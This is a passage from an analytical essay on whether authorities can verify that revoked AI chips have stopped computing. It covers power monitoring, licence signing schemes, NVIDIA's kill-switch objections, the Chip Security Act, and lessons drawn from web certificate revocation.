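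Power meters and network taps can each detect activity that the other misses. A meter registers a computation whose results never leave the building, and a tap can record results leaving even if the chips that produced them used too little power to stand out.

### Chips that nobody has enrolled

All these instruments monitor buildings that the verifier already knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten, who write for the Existential Risk Observatory, use data from the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate how many chips might be elsewhere. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (15%). It has traced 15.7 million chips (78%) to the company that owns them, but a verifier who knows the owner still doesn't know which building to inspect. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller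 companies and unknown owners.

A determined search could find more than the 15%, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, still a hundred times the number in the example.

Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. A data centre of that size can fit in a building of only 2,000 square metres, but it needs the cooling equipment of a much larger one. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open analysis, in which a classifier found every facility in its sample above that size and missed all four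 below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the operator in the example is at the limit and could move its chips to ten sites of 1,000 each, which satellites would not reliably detect.

An observer can find a data centre by its cooling towers but can't tell from them whether it is running, because the towers remain when the chips stop. Electricity records can show a large, steady load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can also draw one, and an operator with its own generators may not appear in the records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its operator deliberately hides them.

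A revocation check covers only the chips on the authority's list. If the operator has 10,000 enrolled chips and another 2,000 bought from smugglers, inspectors can switch off and seal all 10,000 and get correct readings every time, while the 2,000 keep working. Licensing schemes have the same gap. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner whose chips nobody can locate could decline to update the firmware.

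Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored, so an operator could avoid monitoring by dividing 10,000 chips into 625 groups. The draft forbids this, but someone would have to discover it. To detect covert projects, Scher relies most on intelligence work and whistleblowers, and cites as a model a US financial regulator's programme that has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

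New chips are easier to track than old ones. A handful of companies make the most advanced processors and memory, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today. If it does, the hidden chips left to find are mostly those already sold.

### Staff, secrets and delay

Operators have good reasons to dislike these checks. Inspectors would walk through commercial and perhaps military data centres, where they might see or steal valuable information. The draft treaty allows more automated instruments and less foreign access at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal rules could look unfair. Baker and colleagues add that verification without adequate restraint could hinder innovation and concentrate power. A switched-off cluster would reveal less than a working one, although its disks may still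 hold models and customers' data. The verifier also needs only occasional power readings, not the finely detailed ones that might reveal what a working chip was computing.

Staffing depends on how often inspectors have to be present. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so stationing two inspectors at each would take 670 to 2,650 people. Many of these buildings contain few AI chips or none, and only those with revoked chips would need a verified power-off. But watching a building day and night would take more than two people, because one post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs.

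Inspectors also take time to arrive. The draft suggests that they should be able to reach every monitored cluster within 12 hours of an international airport, but a dispute about access could last much longer. A two-week dispute would give the operator 140,000 chip-days, compared with the 190,000 that its unexpired licences allowed in the original example. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections that the host may not refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever used this right, so there is little experience of what happens when a government is required to admit inspectors.

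The reply to these objections is that physical evidence can still be trusted when the chip is compromised. An operator with chip 4,217's private key can forge its replies, but can't make it compute without electricity. To cheat, the operator has to attack the instruments, for example by feeding the meter a false signal or the camera an old recording. The verifier has more reason to trust the instruments than the chip, because it can choose simple ones, install several from different makers, and take any of them away for examination. The operator would have to falsify the output of the power meter, the cooling sensors and the cameras at the same time.

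I find this view convincing for a building that inspectors have already searched, though nobody seems to have tested it on a data centre whose operator is trying to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten call complete shutdown reliable even in the worst case, because the operator can cut power to the whole facility from a single point. They don't say how rival governments would confirm that each had cut the power.

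Once the instruments are installed, much of the monitoring can be remote. Meters, temperature sensors, cameras and electronic seals can send signed readings over a network, with nonces or timestamps to prevent replay. If the readings stop, the verifier knows at once which building to visit. Missing readings are more informative than a lack of response from a revoked chip, because the instruments are supposed to keep reporting while the chips are off. People still have to visit the site to count the chips, look for a second power line, examine the seals, and find out why a meter has stopped reporting.

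## The view that remote disabling should not be built in

A licence lock that works as intended lets whoever signs the licences stop 10,000 chips in another company's building. Some people oppose building any such lock because they don't trust anyone to hold that power or to keep it safe. They call the lock a "kill switch", meaning any built-in way to disable a chip remotely, or a "backdoor", meaning a way into a machine that bypasses its owner.

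The best-known statement of this view is NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by the company's chief security officer from August 2025. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), the post followed a summons from the Chinese regulator over alleged security risks in NVIDIA's AI chips. The regulator had claimed that the chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips have kill switches or backdoors, and urged American policymakers not to require them. The company has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

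### A switch in the wrong hands

NVIDIA argues that kill switches would help hackers and hostile actors, because a single weakness could let them shut down whole systems. Its processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as in AI data centres. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expands on this argument in its analysis of the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, as introduced in May 2025. The Center warns that attackers who exploited a disabling mechanism could make all American-made chips useless and shut down the systems that depend on them, which could lead to deaths in hospitals or critical infrastructure. Older chips might keep the weakness even after designers had removed it from new ones. The Center applies the same warning to periodic licences, including those RAND and CNAS propose.

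The damage a thief could do with a stolen signing key depends on which messages the chip acts on. If chips stop whenever they receive a signed order, the thief could stop every chip within reach in minutes. With expiring licences, there is no stop order to sign. The thief could sign new licences, which would keep revoked chips running but wouldn't stop anyone else's. To stop chips that still have permission, an attacker would have to keep new licences from reaching them, for instance by knocking out the signing service, destroying the keys, or altering the authority's records so that it refused honest customers. The chips would still run until their licences expired, giving the authority time to notice.

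The objection is therefore much stronger against a stop order than against an expiring licence. It still applies somewhat to licences, because a flaw in the licence-checking firmware might give an attacker a quicker way to stop the chip. But a similar danger already exists without licences, because someone who stole the manufacturer's firmware key and broke into a data centre's servers could probably install firmware that never lets the chips start.

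### Two signatures out of three

NVIDIA's post recommends "defense in depth", which means layering safeguards so that no single failure can shut a system down. The same principle can protect the signing keys. Petrie suggested requiring several regulators to sign each licence.

Suppose a chip accepts a licence only if two of three parties have signed it. The parties are the regulator in the exporting country, the regulator in the operator's country, and an international body. Each has its own private key, and the chip stores the three matching public keys.

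Suppose a thief copies the international body's key. The thief can't issue a licence alone, and can't stop any chips, because the two regulators can still sign. But the thief needs only one more signature to issue a licence. If the operator's government wants the chips to keep running, it can supply that signature, and the 10,000 chips will keep running after the other two parties have withdrawn permission. Two-of-three signing protects well against a criminal who steals one key, but poorly if one of the signers also sides with the operator.

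Suppose instead that nobody has stolen a key, but the exporting country's regulator refuses to sign because of a trade dispute. The other two sign, and the chips keep running. This protects customers against misuse by a single government, but it also prevents the exporting country from revoking anything by itself. If the operator's government kept signing, the exporting country would have to persuade the international body to refuse as well in order to withdraw permission on 1 March.

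If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* parties, a thief needs *k* keys to forge one, and the chips stop only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 parties refuse to sign.

| Signatures needed | Keys needed to forge a licence | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to *n* + 1, so if the number of parties is fixed, making licences harder to forge means fewer parties are needed to stop the chips. Rival governments might prefer three of three because each could then stop the other's chips. Buyers would probably like it least for the same reason.

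If each key had a 1% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief would obtain at least two of the three is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

This is about a thirtieth of the risk with a single key. But thefts may not be independent. If all three parties bought the same signing device, one flaw in it could expose all three keys.

After discovering a theft, the parties would want the chips to stop accepting the stolen key, but both remaining parties would then have to sign every licence, so either could stop all the chips by refusing. The manufacturer could restore the third signer with a firmware update if the public keys are in firmware, but not if they are wired into the silicon. A threshold signature avoids this problem. Each party holds a share of one private key, and any two can jointly produce a signature that the chip checks with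 one public key. After a theft, the parties can replace all three shares without changing anything on the chip.

### Lost keys and long outages

A lost key has the same effect as a refusal, because that party can no longer sign. Two-of-three signing still works if one key is lost, but not if two are. Backup copies reduce this risk, but each one is another copy that thieves could steal.

Petrie's proposal to use separate keys for separate batches of chips limits the damage if keys are lost or stolen. If the authority divided 20 million chips into 200 batches of 100,000, losing the keys for one batch would affect 0.5% of the chips. With three signers, the scheme would need 600 private keys. Separate keys would help much less if each signer kept all 200 of its keys in one device, because it could then lose them all in a single burglary or fire.

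Networks and signing services also fail, which could stop honest customers' chips. Suppose the authority tops up each chip's allowance every week to 30 days of continuous running. If the service fails just before a top-up, the chips still have 23 days left, so an attacker would have to block renewals for more than three weeks before honest customers lost any chips. But if the authority revokes permission just after a top-up, an operator with 10,000 chips can still do 300,000 chip-days of work. Topping up to 14 days would reduce this to 140,000 chip-days, but it would also reduce the minimum protection against an outage to 7 days. Each extra day of protection therefore allows up to 10,000 more chip-days of use after revocation.

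The authority could give customers different allowances, such as 90 days for a hospital and only a week for a company under suspicion. However, it would then need to know which customers deserve suspicion before it has reason to revoke their permission.

None of these measures prevents misuse by the signers. If enough of them agree to shut down a law-abiding customer, its chips will stop when their licences run out.

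### Buyers who fear another government

NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. It rejects the comparison to a smartphone's remote wipe, which is optional and controlled by the user. Revocation can't be either, because its purpose is to stop an operator who wants to continue. A manufacturer could publish the licence terms and have each buyer accept them in the sales contract, as Intel does with the chip functions it licenses. This would answer the complaint that users don't know about the switch, but it wouldn't satisfy a buyer who accepted the terms in 2026 and lost the use of its chips in a political dispute in 2028.

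The Center predicts that such concerns, together with higher power consumption and slower processing, could lead countries to buy from other suppliers, including Chinese firms. The Chinese regulator's questioning of NVIDIA shows that suspicion alone can cause trouble. But by NVIDIA's account its chips contained no switch, so leaving one out hadn't protected the company from the accusation. A published design that foreign experts could inspect might reassure buyers more than a denial. Making the buyer's government one of three signers would prevent the United States from stopping the chips on its own, though this would do little to reassure a buyer who expected the third signer to side with the United States.

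Nobody seems to have measured how much a lock would reduce chip sales. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reports that China accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of NVIDIA's sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by December 2026 NVIDIA had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. The customers that NVIDIA could still lose over a kill switch are therefore mostly in other countries. For now they have few other sources of the most advanced chips, but the Center is concerned about what they will do over time.

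### Untested methods

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, wrote a letter opposing the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to be tracked, a much smaller demand than disabling them. The letter called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

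The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that prototypes of location checks already work on H100s, and that NVIDIA has called software-based location verification technically feasible. It also objects to trade associations' demand for testing "at a global deployment scale" before the requirements take effect, because nobody can test at that scale without deploying the technology. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could implement the tracking measures. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

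These replies are fairly convincing about location, but not about licence locks, which have no published tests against an attacker. Honest customers would also need evidence that a lock won't stop their chips by mistake.

The usual remedy for an untested security design is public review, in which outsiders attack it before any law requires the design. NVIDIA and the Center both cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while preserving government access. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, exposed a major flaw that let users keep the encryption and shut the government out. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The Center describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access, but Blaze's result is more relevant to the risk that operators will evade a lock than to the risk that intruders will take control of it.

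Reviewers of a licence lock would need the circuit designs and the firmware, most of which NVIDIA does not publish. Publishing them shouldn't weaken a sound lock, because its security depends on keeping the signing keys secret, not the design. But review can miss flaws, and a manufacturer can't repair a flaw in circuits it has already sold. That is a good reason to test a lock on a small number of chips before putting it in all of them.

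### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, the US bill central to this argument, would let officials locate diverted chips but not deactivate them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), a Spanish-language report on Foster's interview.

A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (*Chip Security Act*). By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act in the final defence package with minimal changes. The Act was therefore likely to become law, but the leaders had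 not yet released the package and Congress still had to pass it.

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the wording that the bill's House sponsor proposed in June for the defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. It could be any of the following, or a combination:

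- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks in which the chip answers signals from a trusted server
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

An "attestation" here is a company's formal statement about its inventory, not a message a chip signs with its key. An exporter might therefore comply without adding any remote check to the chip. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits needn't be unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrive.

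The June text also provides that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only in certain places.) CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, commenting on a draft of the bill, says it prohibits features that disable a chip without due process. The June wording is weaker than a prohibition, because it only rules out reading the Act as an order to require a kill switch and doesn't expressly forbid one. Lawyers would have to determine whether the Secretary could impose one under another power.

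The Center's strongest warning was about the 2025 Senate bill, which required officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The June text does not contain that phrase, but the Secretary would still have to assess methods for preventing "unauthorized use" and could later require stronger mechanisms. If the Act became law in December 2026 with the June deadlines, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027. The first assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due a year later, and the Secretary would then have up to two years to require them, so any such requirement might not come until the end of 2030.

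### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster wants to go further. In May 2025, Reuters reported that he was planning a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from booting. Reuters described preventing booting as technically more complex than tracking, and the June text of the Chip Security Act covers only tracking. In November 2026, Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Newsroom America, advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and would have to pass a licence check before connecting.

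The bill would bring something close to the licence schemes of Petrie and others into US legislation, but much depends on details Foster has not yet settled in public. If chip 4,217 checks its licence only when it boots, an operator who loses permission on 1 March can keep it running until the next restart, and has good reason to delay restarting it. If the chip checks only before joining a network, the operator might avoid the check by staying connected or working offline. Petrie's meter avoids both problems by halting the chip when its allowance runs out. The bill would also have to specify who signs the licences and whether chips already sold need them, and the objectors will presumably raise both points.

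### What Fleet Intelligence reports

While Congress negotiated, NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would itself require certain overseas cloud providers specialising in AI to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA will also visit customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that NVIDIA gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published penalties for providers that don't comply.

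TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence, a system in which the customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads measurements from the GPUs, without changing their settings, and sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the system can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. Hopper chips such as the H100 can use the monitoring but not this check.

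NVIDIA has developed a method that estimates a chip's location by combining these measurements with network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. As in the timed memory tests, a quick answer can't have come from far away. If a chip answers a server's challenge within 3 milliseconds, it can be at most about 300 km from that server. An operator can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless something nearer the server answers for it.

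Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is usually enough to identify a country, but it may not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia. NVIDIA hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Even so, location checks can help officials decide where to investigate, because a chip that reports from the wrong country or stops reporting is suspicious.

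But a correct location doesn't show that the authority's revocation took effect. In the original example, the customer under sanctions could use the chips over the internet while every chip stayed in its authorised building. Fleet Intelligence would report the same identities and the same location before and after 1 March, whether the chips had locked or were still working for the customer.

The measurements might show that a chip was busy, but the program that collects them runs on the operator's servers, so the operator may be able to falsify any unsigned reading. Proof that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact would not fill this gap, because today's chips can run in that state without a licence. The program also can't enforce a revocation, because it only reads from the GPU, and the chip can still compute if the operator uninstalls it.

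## Can any reply show that a chip has stopped?

When an operator uninstalls a monitoring program, its reports stop arriving. They also stop when a server breaks down or someone pulls out a cable, and the verifier sees no difference. People who doubt that remote checks can confirm a revocation make the same argument about the chips themselves:

1. Every message between a chip and the verifier passes through equipment that the operator controls.
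2. The operator can discard any of these messages, so it can make a chip in any condition look silent.
3. Silence is therefore compatible with every condition the chip might be in, including full-speed work.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* starts from the problem that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. The shielding also blocks any reply confirming that the chip has stopped.

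### What silence can mean

The table shows what the verifier would receive from chip 4,217 in seven situations.

| Situation | Is the chip computing? | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Locked, and the operator forwards messages | No | A signed "unlicensed" reply |
| Locked, and the operator blocks messages | No | Nothing |
| Permanently disabled | No | Nothing, unless the circuit that signs has survived |
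| Broken | No | Nothing |
| Unplugged | No | Nothing |
| Hidden and working | Yes | Nothing |
| Working, while another computer answers with a copy of its key | Yes | A signed "unlicensed" reply |

The number of silent chips does tell the verifier something. The Meta training run mentioned earlier had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 chips. At that rate, 10,000 chips would have:

466 ÷ 54 × (10,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 5.4 interruptions a day

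If each interruption put one chip out of service for 11 days, about 60 chips would be silent at any time. An honest operator could therefore easily have 60 silent chips, but would struggle to explain 3,000. Chance would move the total by about 8 in either direction, so another 20 hidden chips might pass unnoticed. An operator that repaired its machines quickly could hide more chips without raising the total.

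Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could also define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, so that the authority wouldn't have to prove what a silent chip was doing. The operator would have to produce the chip for inspection or accept a penalty. But an operator that values the computing enough will accept the penalty, and the verifier still won't know which of the 60 chips are running.

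### What must hold for a signed "unlicensed" reply to count

In Petrie's firmware design, a chip without a valid licence already sends an error message. He doesn't describe this message as signed, so the operator's software could produce it on behalf of any chip. To make it evidence, the chip would have to sign it together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier would then need five things to be true:

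- The nonce is fresh, so the reply isn't an old recording.
- Nobody has copied the chip's private key.
- The chip is running honest firmware. Altered firmware could report a lock that it doesn't enforce.
- The reply comes from the right device, and the part that signs still controls the part that computes.
- The operator can't undo the locked state afterwards, for example by restoring old memory.

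The verifier can guarantee only the first of these by itself, because it chooses the nonce. The design of NVIDIA's attestation key helps with the third, because the key, as Gu and colleagues describe it, depends partly on measurements of the firmware. A chip that started with altered firmware would produce a different key and couldn't sign with the original one, if the measurements covered the altered part.

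The fourth condition is less obvious. An accelerator is an assembly of computing dies, memory and the layer that connects them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers may exploit weaknesses at these connections to take the parts apart and reassemble them without altering any single chip. A security processor cut off from the computing circuits could accurately report that it held no licence, even if those circuits were still running.

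If the verifier is 95% sure of each of the other four conditions and treats them as independent, it can be only about 81% sure that all four hold (0.95⁴). Collecting 9,940 replies barely raises that figure, because they all depend on the same firmware and the same method of storing keys.

Even a truthful "unlicensed" reply does not show that the operator has run out of licences, because the chip can report only on those in its own memory. An operator could keep three unused licences on a memory stick, let the chip run out, collect a genuine "unlicensed" reply, and load the next licence a minute later. The reply should therefore include the serial number of the last licence the chip opened, which the authority can compare with its ledger. If the authority has issued licences 1 to 40 and the chip last opened number 37, the operator may still have three unused licences.

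Petrie's rule that each licence must have a higher number than the last could also be used to cancel licences, although he doesn't propose this. The authority could issue a closing licence, number 41, that allows only one clock cycle. After opening it, the chip would reject numbers 38 to 40. A signed reply from the chip with 41 as the last licence number would show that it had no usable licence left. But the operator has to load the closing licence, and has a reason to do so only if it wants to prove its compliance.

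### The moment of checking and the time that follows

A signed reply does not show what the chip does between one question and the next, but a usage meter could. If each reply included a running total of all the cycles the chip had ever performed, two replies a month apart with the same total would show that it had done no work in that month. The total would have to survive a loss of power, and the operator must not be able to reset it.

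The meter covers only the time before the latest reply. After that, the verifier depends on the lock, and some locks are easier to reopen than others. The authority could reverse the closing licence by issuing licence 42, which is useful if it made a mistake or settles its dispute with the operator. But someone who stole the authority's signing key could issue licence 42 too.

A burned fuse is harder to reverse, because no later message can restore it, whether genuine or forged. A chip could confirm its own deactivation like this:

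1. The authority signs a deactivation order that names the chip and contains a fresh nonce.
2. The chip checks the order, then burns a fuse. From then on, its start-up code finds the burned fuse and refuses to enable the computing circuits.
3. The chip reads the fuse back and signs a receipt containing its identity, the nonce and the state of the fuse.
4. The operator forwards the receipt to the verifier.

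The chip must burn the fuse before it signs the receipt. If it signed first, the operator could cut the power between the two steps and have both a valid receipt and a working chip. If the operator cuts the power after the fuse has burned, the chip can still sign the receipt the next time it starts.

This works only if the signing circuit survives. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss damaging the chip itself, by fracturing the silicon or using heat to destroy its wiring and transistors. That damage would be much harder to repair than a fuse, but the chip couldn't sign anything afterward.

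In the version of Petrie's licence scheme that burns a fuse for every licence, the chip could achieve the same result without a special fuse by burning all its remaining fuses at once. It could then never accept another licence, because it would have no fuse left to record it.

Permanent deactivation also makes errors permanent. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, a mistaken order for 10,000 chips would destroy $300 million of hardware. Opponents of kill switches fear this kind of order because a thief with the signing key could use it against honest customers. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, and these risks are a strong reason to apply that rule to deactivation orders. Even an approved order won't reach a chip if the operator blocks it.

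Neither of Petrie's designs includes a deactivation receipt. The sealed enclosure that Petrie and Aarne describe erases the signing key when it disables an accelerator.

### How software companies take back a licence

Commercial software licensing already has something close to a deactivation receipt. Thales' *License Revocation by End Users (Client-Side)* describes how customers can give up a licence for software protected by the company's Sentinel system, for example after buying a new laptop. The customer runs a tool from the software's vendor on the machine that holds the licence. The tool revokes the licence and creates a C2V (customer-to-vendor) file, which the customer uploads to a server. The server validates the request and credits the licence back for use elsewhere. The product remains visible on the old machine but is marked as revoked, and attempts to use it fail.

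Some of the restrictions would also suit chips. Thales doesn't allow the procedure if someone has cloned the product, presumably because the customer could return the licence from one copy and keep using the other. Rollback on a chip has much the same effect. Thales also accepts the return of a limited-use licence only if the customer has never used it. Under a similar rule, a chip operator could return its unused licences but not the one it was running on.

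The main difference is that a software customer has a reason to complete the procedure, because returning the licence earns a credit or a refund. An operator whose permission has ended gains nothing by providing a receipt unless the authority offers something in return, such as the deposit paid on each chip. The deposit would have to be worth more than the chip's further use. The threat is also milder in Thales' case, because a customer who forged the file would gain only an extra copy of some software.

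### What happened to revocation on the web

Web security engineers have dealt for much longer with the choice between cancelling a permission and letting it expire. A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which an issuer confirms that a public key belongs to that site. Someone who steals the matching private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, unless browsers receive notice that the issuer has revoked it.

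Browsers have had two main ways to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The issuer can publish a certificate revocation list (CRL), which the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* defines as a regularly updated, time-stamped and signed list of revoked certificates. A browser can also ask about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". According to *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026), an updated list can take days to appear, so a browser may rely on old information.

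The harder problem is what a browser should do when no answer comes. It can refuse the connection (hard-fail) or accept the certificate anyway (soft-fail). ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), by a developer of Google's Chrome browser, explains why browsers use soft-fail. Hotel networks often block status checks until the guest has logged in, and if browsers required an answer, an attacker could make many websites unreachable by disabling one status server. But anyone who can impersonate a website to a victim must already control some of the victim's traffic, and can usually block the status check too. The same developer's earlier ImperialViolet post, *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compares soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers still use soft-fail.

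A signed answer may also be out of date. OCSP answers stay valid for several days, so an attacker can save a "good" answer from before the revocation and replay it afterwards.

Chrome's developers responded by sending browsers a daily list of the most important revocations. An attacker then has to block every update after the revocation, not just the check during the attack. That is difficult for someone running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot in a café, but an operator that owns the building and its network can block messages to its chips for years.

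### Permission that has to be renewed

In his 1998 paper *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, Ronald Rivest argued that the party accepting a certificate should decide how recent it must be, because that party bears the risk of a wrong decision. He wrote that the simplest proof of recency is a newly issued certificate, and that the party seeking acceptance should fetch it. He preferred statements that confirm a permission to statements that withdraw one.

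Expiring chip licences follow the same preference, and leave the operator to fetch the messages that keep its chips running.

Issuers usually promised that a certificate was good until its expiry date unless the user heard that it had been revoked, so users had to keep checking. Rivest thought it better to guarantee the certificate for a stated period. An expiring chip licence gives its holder that kind of guarantee, because nobody can take back an allowance the holder already has. Honest customers can rely on this, but an operator that has lost permission can also use up its remaining allowance.

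The web has since moved towards expiry. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Of 30 issuers, 25 voted in favour and none against. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) calls relying on revocation alone untenable, partly because issuers don't always revoke certificates when they should. It calls validity periods and their enforcement "incredibly reliable".

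Let's Encrypt, a large certificate issuer, now offers certificates that last 160 hours. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) says one reason is that revocation is unreliable. Petrie's example chip licence of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts about 163 hours at 1.7 GHz, almost the same as the web's shortest certificates. But those certificates are optional, and the vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still last 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

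The web still uses revocation. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 but still publishes revocation lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that the service had been answering about 340 billion requests a month. Let's Encrypt closed it mainly for privacy, because each request revealed to the issuer which website someone was visiting. If a chip authority issued very short licences, each renewal would similarly reveal how much customers were using their chips.

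Revocation lists can work when the person checking them is outside the attacker's control. The 2014 post on ImperialViolet gives the example of someone who receives a program by email and checks whether its certificate is still good. The sender can't normally interfere with that check. Similarly, an honest company that wanted to rent chips could use its own network to look up their serial numbers on the authority's published list and refuse any that the authority had revoked, but the customer under sanctions in the original example wouldn't check it.

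Web browsers enforce expiry reliably largely because their users want them to, since rejecting an expired certificate protects users from fraud. A chip, however, has to reject an expired licence against the wishes of its operator, who owns the chip and can spend months tampering with it.

The same difference affects receipts. Rivest proposed reporting a stolen key by publishing a "suicide note", a message signed with that key that declares it dead. It doesn't matter whether the owner or the thief signs it, because either way nobody should trust the key any longer. A chip's deactivation receipt is also a signed message, declaring that the chip has stopped, but a thief with the key has good reason to forge it, because the verifier would then believe that the chip had stopped while it was still working.

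### The most a revoked chip can still do

Expiring licences let the authority calculate a limit on further use without any reply. Let *L* be the amount of work that one licence allows, and *s* the number of unused licences the operator holds for a chip when the authority stops issuing them. The licence in use has at most *L* left, and each unused licence adds another *L*. If the lock holds, the chip's remaining work is therefore at most:

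*L* + *sL* = (*s* + 1)*L*

With *L* = 10¹⁵ cycles, a chip running at 1.7 GHz uses up one licence in about 588,000 seconds. Suppose it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the H100's advertised peak for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. For 10,000 chips with no unused licences, the limit is:

10,000 × 588,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

| Unused licences per chip (*s*) | Time to use them up at full speed | Chip-days for 10,000 chips | Operations for 10,000 chips |
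|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 days | 68,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 13.6 days | 136,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 27.2 days | 272,000 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |

For comparison, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Three unused licences per chip would allow almost that much training after revocation. The operator could pass the threshold with software that keeps the circuits busier, because the licence limits cycles rather than operations. At the chip's peak rate, which a cautious authority would assume, the last row would be about 2.4 × 10²⁵.

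The authority can also work backwards from the amount of computing it is willing to risk. To keep the total below 10²⁴ operations with *s* = 0, each licence could last at most:

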